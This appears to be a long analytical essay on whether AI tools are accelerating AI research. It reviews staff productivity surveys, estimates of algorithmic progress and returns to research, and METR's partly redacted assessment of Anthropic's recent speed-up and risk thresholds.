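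Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI. METR looked more closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the first trial, but they may also have overcorrected, or they may do work for which AI is less useful.

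The median respondent said they would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This is weak evidence about productivity, because the employer receives most of the benefit when staff get more done. METR suggests testing such answers by taking AI away from some people for a month.

### What AI companies report about their own work

Engineers at AI companies may gain more than other programmers because they have early access to new models and a lot of practice using them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The eightfold rise in daily code per engineer since 2024 that Kwa analysed comes from the same post.

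Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of how much faster people work. If an engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024 and 20% of it came from sources other than Claude, that 20% would still be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Some of this remainder is automatically generated, and some is Claude's work that Anthropic failed to attribute, so it doesn't show that people write more code themselves. Still, Claude could write most of the code while replacing much less than 80% of what people used to write.

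Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and Kwa inferred from it only that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. Anthropic has also hit the bottleneck that He and colleagues studied, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, Claude found about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website.

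In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then an internal model. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with it as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. This restriction should exclude low-value work that people do only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

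Such additional work can greatly affect estimates of time saved. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. If she counted those four years of work as one month's output, she would have worked 48 times as fast. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic describes them as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so it presumably didn't consider them worth four years of an engineer's time.

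Anthropic has less evidence about research than about coding. In one project, AI agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers, and the agents' method didn't transfer well to full-scale models.

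Anthropic also examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what to do next without showing it what happened afterwards. Another copy of Claude, which could see the outcome, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore help researchers avoid some mistakes, but these results don't show that it has better judgement overall.

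In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, and none had reached AL5.

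This is a rapid change in how people work, but the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the tasks Claude leads used to take up 26% of staff time and now took none, people could finish the same mix of projects 1.35 times as fast. They still have to supervise those tasks, which would lower the gain, but Claude also speeds up many of the others, which would raise it. The index measures neither effect. Anthropic built it from internal messages and documents, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that letting AI judge AI's work is risky.

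OpenAI also published an update on automating research that month, *Research acceleration*, as Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI said that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. OpenAI's claim is mainly about the length of the tasks AI can handle, while Anthropic's index is about how much of the work AI does. To compare the two or convert either into labour uplift, researchers would need to know how much human time each system saves.

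### Why a fourfold estimate may not mean a fourfold gain

Employees who estimate how much AI raises their output have to guess what they would have produced without it. METR's first trial showed how badly people can judge this. The result also depends on how a company asks the question and what it does with the answers.

METR found several such problems when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, and relied largely on a survey of 16 employees. One question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer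 as someone who thought it was 45%.

Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Five people initially chose an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't question the people whose answers implied a low risk. One of the five never answered the question, but METR found in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

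These flaws would make AI look less capable, whereas the developers in METR's trial had overestimated how much it helped them. Staff surveys can therefore be wrong in either direction. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers, for example by running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the direction. A survey about replacing an entry-level researcher might miss this.

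Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tests the fourfold estimate by working out its implications. On his assumptions, a true fourfold labour uplift would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. That would already be close to a doubling, which Anthropic regards as a "dramatic acceleration". Yet Anthropic said that a doubling would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed, which would be 40-fold if it had observed a fourfold uplift. Greenblatt estimates that about 5.3-fold would be enough, and he attributes a figure of about eightfold to a model by the AI Futures Project. Either Anthropic has a very different model of how labour affects progress, or its survey didn't measure labour uplift.

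Greenblatt suggests the survey may have mostly captured people's general impressions, and asks Anthropic to say so if it agrees. Staff may also have had different comparisons in mind. Making every employee four times as fast is worth more than having four times as many employees, because a larger staff has to divide up the work and coordinate. Staff who were instead thinking of the time saved on this week's tasks would probably have given too high a figure.

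His own low-confidence estimate was that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as productive overall and 1.75 times as productive at research engineering. Under his formula, an uplift of 1.55 makes AI progress about 18% faster. If he became convinced that the uplift was really fourfold, he would expect AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, mainly because AI would already have to be far more capable than he had thought.

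This argument depends on Greenblatt's judgement of how labour affects progress and how capable the models are, so it doesn't prove that the fourfold estimate is wrong. But Anthropic's assessment of its research is also more modest than its employees' estimates. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold labour uplift would roughly double the speed of research. That is hard to reconcile with the company's assessment unless labour matters less than he assumes, which he considers possible.

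METR and Greenblatt both think better surveys could settle some of this. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or people who study productivity, who may judge this better than the employees do. Greenblatt would rather hear from a few employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means than from a representative sample. He also wants an outside organisation to run the surveys, so that it can ask the same questions at every AI company.

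## Is AI research becoming more productive, or only better funded?

Staff at AI companies seem to get more done with AI tools, but their employers have also hired many more people and bought far more computing power. Research productivity accounts for both changes by dividing progress by the input behind it. For AI, progress usually means the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and the input can be researchers, experiment compute, AI labour or the total cost of all three.

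The choice of input can reverse the answer. An invented company has these results:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of algorithmic efficiency | 1.5 | 2 |
| Researchers | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Spending on salaries | $1 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Spending on computing and AI labour | $1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Doublings per 1,000 researchers | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Doublings per $1 billion | 0.75 | 0.5 |

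The company's researchers became 11% more productive while its research became a third less productive, so enthusiasts and sceptics can each truthfully cite a figure that supports their view.

Measured research productivity also depends on how a company counts AI labour. Suppose a new model does twice as much research on the same chips. Productivity has risen if the company counts AI labour by its cost, but if it counts the work done, the gain shows up as more input instead. Counting by cost makes more sense when asking whether companies get more progress for their money.

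### Why productivity can fall while returns stay high

In their study of chips, Bloom and colleagues defined research productivity as the growth rate of progress divided by the amount of research. By that definition, AI research has almost certainly become less productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume, from figures on staff and chips, that research input at leading AI companies roughly triples every year. For productivity to stay constant, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would also have to triple every year. No estimate shows acceleration like this, in which a threefold gain in efficiency one year would be followed by a 27-fold gain the next and an almost 20,000-fold gain the year after.

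Such a decline is normal when a technology improves exponentially, and it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Productivity in chip research fell 18-fold while the returns to research, r, were about 5. The feedback loop depends on r, which compares progress with the growth of research input instead of its size. As long as both grow steadily,

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input.

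These growth rates are continuously compounded, so a tripling counts as ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If efficiency and input both triple every year, r is 1, even though progress per unit of input falls by two thirds each year. For AI agents to strengthen the feedback loop by making research more productive, a given percentage increase in input would have to yield more progress than before.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

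Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold yearly gain between 2012 and 2023 by fitting a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models. Eth and Davidson report that the compute needed probably halved every 5 to 14 months, a gain of 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year.

This method has to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, although both improved together. If the developers with the best algorithms in a given year also use the most compute, the method attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute, and its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If the best algorithms come from developers with little compute, the estimate is too high.

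*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to avoid this problem by first comparing models that differ only in scale. Meta trained each of three generations of its Llama models in several sizes with the same methods, so the differences within a generation show how much capability compute adds by itself. Any further improvement in frontier models must then come from better algorithms or data. The yearly gain in efficiency is

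exp(Δb / k),

where Δb is the capability that frontier models gain in a year beyond what their extra compute explains, and k is the capability gained when the natural logarithm of compute rises by one. The average values are 0.297 and 0.168, which give a gain of about sixfold a year.

Small errors in k change the estimate a lot because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20 and imply a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12 and imply a 20-fold gain. When compute seems to help less, the method attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. Across the three generations, the full range is from no gain to a 50-fold gain. The paper treats the Llama 3.1 result as less reliable but has no explanation for why it differs. Tracking the models with the best algorithms at each time, instead of the most capable ones, raised the central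 estimate to ninefold.

The increase from a threefold estimate in 2024 to a sixfold one in 2025 doesn't show that algorithms have started to improve faster. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while the 2025 estimate uses benchmark scores, which also reflect later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason before they answer. The two estimates also use different methods, and their ranges overlap.

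MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold for catch-up progress comes from grouping models by capability. In the typical group, the compute needed to reach that capability falls 16-fold a year. The estimate's author expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

Catching up to the frontier can take less compute than advancing it. For example, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model's training compute won't include the compute used to train the larger one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out such models for this reason. In the discussion of MIRI's post, a critic thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data. The critic also pointed out that newer models more often have reasoning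 training. The author replied that this is itself algorithmic progress. Both have a point, because better reasoning is a real improvement but also moves some of the computing from training to use.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists two other figures close to the threefold estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guesses about fourfold, and the falling prices of openly available models imply a threefold gain after allowing for cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Amodei's figure is a guess and prices measure something different from training compute. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

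### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with modern or older components and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, the inventions they tested made a model only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding other studies' estimates for better data and a few more inventions raised the gain to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

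Much of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which works better at larger scale. It began to replace an earlier design, the LSTM, in 2017. In these experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it would be about 350-fold with 2023 computing budgets. They also find that a better way to divide compute between larger models and more training data gives a 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Including smaller inventions, they account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the better division of compute, which both depend on scale, supply 88% of that gain, measured in doublings.

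A company can therefore gain algorithmic efficiency just by buying more chips. Suppose it trains ever larger "mixture of experts" models, which run only part of the model for each piece of text and are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Its algorithmic efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't rise relative to an ordinary transformer. The comparison with the LSTM would make its research look productive even if its researchers had no new ideas.

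The exact size of these gains is uncertain. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 depend on extrapolating far beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings could make the LSTM look more efficient. Progress at small scale may also have been faster than they found. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results imply only about 1.5-fold a year.

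The dependence on scale may also reflect what researchers were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected their compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. This is plausible, but there is little evidence of how much they would find.

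### Gains that come from better data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers owe most of their gains to better training data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by updating the model and the data separately. They updated the model from GPT-2's design to OLMo-2's, which included several years of improvements. They updated the data from a 2019 collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users to a far larger 2025 collection, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text. Better data accounted for most of the gain, though Patel and Han consider it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

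Capability is just as valuable when it comes from data, so relying on data doesn't make progress slower, but it does affect research productivity because data costs money. Companies buy data and pay people to create it. Leaving this spending out of research input makes research look more productive than it is, but Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any public estimates of how much companies spend.

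It also matters which data AI systems can improve. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text may bring only a one-off gain, but AI systems could help produce the exercises and tests used in later training. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether an explosion would stall because training AI to do each job requires millions of recorded examples of people doing it. It concludes that a data shortage would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

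Algorithms may be starting to contribute more relative to data. In 2025, Millidge saw signs of this in new model designs at DeepSeek and Google and in Muon, a more efficient training method. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, had also started to work well. But this too depended on earlier gains from data, since a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn from success.

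### How fast are research inputs growing?

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Growth at OpenAI and Anthropic was similar between 2022 and 2024. These figures include employees who do no research, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. If that number also more than doubled each year, progress per researcher has probably fallen.

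The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year. This is only a rough guide to the compute used for experiments, because companies also use chips to serve customers and train their final models. One estimate is that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model.

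Cunningham and colleagues combine these inputs by weighting each one's growth rate by its share of research spending. If salaries make up a third of spending and compute two thirds, and staff grow threefold a year while compute grows 3.3-fold, total input grows 3.2-fold. If staff only double each year, total input grows 2.8-fold. Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable round figure if experiment compute has grown about as fast as the world's stock of chips.

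AI labour is the least certain input. The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models rose 100-fold in six months, but the effect on total input depends on how much OpenAI spent on those models. If AI labour made up 5% of research spending and grew tenfold in a year, total input would rise by only about 12%. The same growth would have a much larger effect at a company that spends half its research budget on AI labour.

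Using total spending as the measure would avoid having to add up separate inputs, but no company has published the yearly figures this requires. The figures would also need adjusting for prices, because computing gets cheaper while salaries don't. A company that doubles its spending on computing while the price halves gets four times as much computing. Dividing its progress by dollars would credit its researchers with some of what cheaper chips contributed.

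### How Eth and Davidson estimate returns to research

Eth and Davidson's main estimate of r comes from image recognition, where Epoch AI had compared efficiency gains with growth in research effort. Efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Its central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

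Eth and Davidson also make a cruder comparison for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, which they treat with particular caution.

They then adjust r upwards because these data leave out some kinds of progress. Better prompts, tools and later training multiply the gains from better pre-training and might double r. New capabilities that don't show up as lower costs might double it again. After these adjustments, their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose hardware stays fixed. The data support the starting value of 1.4, but the adjustments are all judgements.

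The efficiency data mostly concern training, but a company can run more AI researchers on the same hardware if its models need less compute to run. The difference probably matters little, because in OpenAI's study of image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

Counting only researchers is a bigger problem, because including any input that grew faster than the number of researchers would lower r. An r of 1.4 means that research effort grew about 1.9-fold a year while efficiency doubled every nine months. As a hypothetical example, if experiment compute tripled every year and made up two thirds of research input, total input would have grown about 2.6-fold a year, and r would be about 1.

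Eth and Davidson wanted research into whether growing hardware had made advances such as the transformer possible. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that hardware growth at least made such advances much more valuable. If much of the measured progress needed larger training runs, r would be lower with fixed hardware, which makes the lower half of Eth and Davidson's range more likely. Preliminary work at Epoch AI points the other way, suggesting that r is at least as high for language models as for image recognition, though it doesn't show what happens when compute stops growing.

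Cunningham and colleagues instead use the figures for leading companies and include compute. They assume that efficiency and research input both triple every year, so their r is 1. Other estimates of algorithmic progress give very different results:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | r if research input triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
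| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.1-fold | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 16-fold | 2.5 |

The first three estimates end in 2023, while the data on research input come mostly from later years. If input grew more slowly before then, those values of r are too low. The table also doesn't show whether r is high enough for a software explosion, because the threshold depends on labour's share of research input. If that share is only a third and compute stays fixed, the threshold is 3, and none of these values reaches it.

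### Have AI agents made research more productive?

No public data series shows productivity per unit of total input rising since AI agents came into use. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures on how much companies spend on running AI for research, the input that agents have changed most. Staff surveys don't fill this gap because they cover how much people get done, not what the company pays for computing. Progress has also become harder to measure because little is known about the training compute of models released since 2024.

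The closest evidence comes from a METR experiment on NanoGPT, an open project whose contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with contributors suggested that each 1% improvement took about $2,500 of human work. An AI agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on AI and experiments. Agents can thus be more productive than people on a small budget but less productive on a large one. The agent was run only once, on one small project, so its results are weak evidence about productivity at a whole company.

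To show whether AI research is becoming more productive, AI companies would have to publish the training compute of new models and test their algorithms at several scales. They would also have to report how many researchers and engineers they employ, and how much they spend on experiments, data and AI labour. Suppose efficiency and research input both tripled every year before agents, and efficiency then started to grow fivefold a year. If input still tripled, r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of input, would have risen from 1 to about 1.5, and research would have become more productive. If input also grew fivefold, r would still be 1, and the faster progress would have come from better funding.

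One year of such data could be misleading, because progress takes time to respond to faster growth in research input. If r is 1 and λ is 1, and input suddenly starts to grow fivefold a year instead of threefold, efficiency rises only 3.7-fold in the first year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of input would give an r of 0.8, wrongly suggesting that research had become less productive. A company would need several years of figures to tell this delay from a real change in r.

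## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

AI progress has sped up at least once in recent years. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. METR's time horizons also began to double more quickly around then. In November 2026, METR reported a more recent speed-up at Anthropic and judged that AI was the main cause. The scores behind the 2024 speed-up are public, but there is little reason to think that AI tools caused it. The case that AI caused the speed-up at Anthropic is stronger, but it depends largely on data that only Anthropic and METR have seen.

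### The speed-up of 2024

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the later figures, METR already suspected that the doubling time had fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but had only six data points. In January 2026, METR added more long tasks, removed some flawed ones and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by Anthropic and others are closer to four months. The essay estimates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year.

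AI tools probably had little to do with the speed-up. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, and in METR's first trial the tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. A likelier cause is that in 2024 companies began to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to put much more computing into training them with reinforcement learning. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. That was five months after the bend in the ECI, but the scores are too scattered to date the bend exactly.

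Shifting compute to reinforcement learning can speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose total training compute quadruples every year and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it. If its share rises to 10% in the first year and 50% in the second, the compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold and then 20-fold. Once the share stops rising, that compute grows only fourfold a year, like the total. The essay therefore forecasts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of training compute.

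Growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had not slowed by September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, an increase of about 16 points a year. During this time, AI went from writing a small part of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

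AI tools could have had an effect even though this rise was steady. If the gains from reinforcement learning were fading, the tools may have made up the difference, sustaining progress rather than speeding it up.

Time horizons can't settle the question either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd checked public measures in spring 2026 and found that Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours, was roughly on the trend since 2024. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview soon afterwards and found a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The measure therefore became unreliable just as AI agents took over much of the coding.

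Todd also looked at revenue, which reflects what customers will pay for AI. The combined revenue of leading AI companies (without Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and growth in the total sped up mostly because Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth has sped up.

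The ECI capability trend follows the best model from any company, so one company could speed up a great deal before the trend changed. Detecting that speedup would require examining the company's own models, including unreleased ones.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop further acceleration. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

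The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the information it had access to. Anthropic provided test scores for internal models, training compute by area, headcount, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, and its spending on running AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met METR frequently and helped with the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

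The main public evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, called AECI. hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic links these to Epoch AI's public data, but the two sets of results overlap too little to compare AECI scores directly with public ECI scores. To measure the change in slope, analysts fit two straight lines that meet at a bend, and divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it. If the index gained 10 points a year before the bend and 19 after, the ratio is 1.9.

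METR's estimate for Anthropic's models since October 2025 is also 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means that Anthropic progressed about twice as fast as before. The interval reflects the scatter of the scores but not every choice an analyst could make. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9.

Estimates like this are less reliable when the change in trend is recent, because few models come after it. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it reported speed-ups of 1.86 to 4.28 times on its index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by forecastingaifutures, calculated that the higher figure would mean 8.6 months of ordinary progress in about two months. METR had more models by October, and its interval is narrower.

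Based on all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The conclusion covers only "well-specified" tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. Most of the METR staff on the project came to this view, but some disagreement remained, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary.

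### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include the detailed description of METR's data and much of its analysis of what might limit further progress.

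thezvi takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was free to publish. METR's own description is more cautious. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The missing material may therefore be more detailed than the public evidence without being more decisive. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

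Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that a full account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the most effective methods. It is less clear why it would apply to summary figures, such as how fast each research input has grown, and outsiders need those figures to judge the cause of the speed-up.

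### How METR concludes that AI is the main cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. Most of its reasoning is redacted, but the public argument is broadly that METR looked for other causes of the speed-up and found them insufficient to explain it.

More training compute is the obvious alternative explanation. Anthropic's compute is growing, but it was also growing before October 2025, and steady growth produces a straight line on the index. Compute would have to grow faster than before to bend the line upwards, and METR is confident that this did not cause the acceleration.

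METR would otherwise have expected little acceleration. Research gets harder as it advances, and part of progress comes directly from training compute. Without faster growth in that compute, a company would have to increase some other research input enormously to double the pace of progress. AI use is one input that has grown that much.

Causes other than AI probably mattered at first. METR thinks they played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but that none of them can explain why it has lasted. For example, a breakthrough worth 10 points raises the index only once, so the company would need another one the next year to maintain the same slope.

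The 2024 speed-up weakens this argument. It has lasted for more than two years, and its most likely cause is the shift of computing into reinforcement learning, so something other than AI research tools can keep progress fast for longer than the single year METR examined. Anthropic could, for instance, have found a training method that keeps producing gains as the company puts more computing into it. METR saw figures on training compute in each area, so it could have looked for a shift of computing toward such a method, but readers can't see what it found.

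In interviews, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own, although there were signs that independent contributions would soon matter more. The pace of research could therefore have doubled without AI replacing researchers.

In informal Slack polls, staff at the company who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In another poll in March, the median respondent had reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Infobae reports that METR gave the new polls little weight, partly because respondents had put little effort into their answers.

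If the twelvefold figure measured labour uplift, it would be hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion. Under Redwood Research's formula, a twelvefold uplift would make algorithmic progress 3.9 times as fast and overall AI progress about 2.9 times as fast. That is at the top of METR's range for the entire speed-up, including the part METR attributes to other causes. The polls are better evidence that AI became more useful during 2026 than of how useful it is.

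METR's two central figures also make it possible to estimate how much slower Anthropic's progress would be without AI. Suppose the index used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 10 points, the index would gain 12 points without it, so AI makes progress 20 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Other combinations give different results:

| Current pace compared with 2024–25 | AI's effect on the pace if it caused 50% of the speed-up | If 80% | If 100% |
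|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 3 times |

These results assume that AI contributed nothing before October 2025. If it already helped a little, its total effect is somewhat larger. Under Redwood Research's formula, an effect of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of about 3.5. That is well below what staff reported in October but above Kwa's July estimate of 2.5, which implied that AI made progress at most about 1.35 times as fast. The models improved between July and October, so both estimates could be right for their time.

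### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic has committed to taking precautions once AI speeds up its research by a certain amount, which Rodriguez describes as enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. It updated the threshold in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026.

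In April 2026, Anthropic said AI was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress, and in the public version of its August report it still wrote "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", which the public wording doesn't convey.

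Brinsa also reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Such measurements aren't nearly precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the true value could as easily be 1.7 as 2.2, the chance that it exceeds 2 is not far below one half. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance but doesn't make it negligible.

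In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgements are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion about the February risk report.

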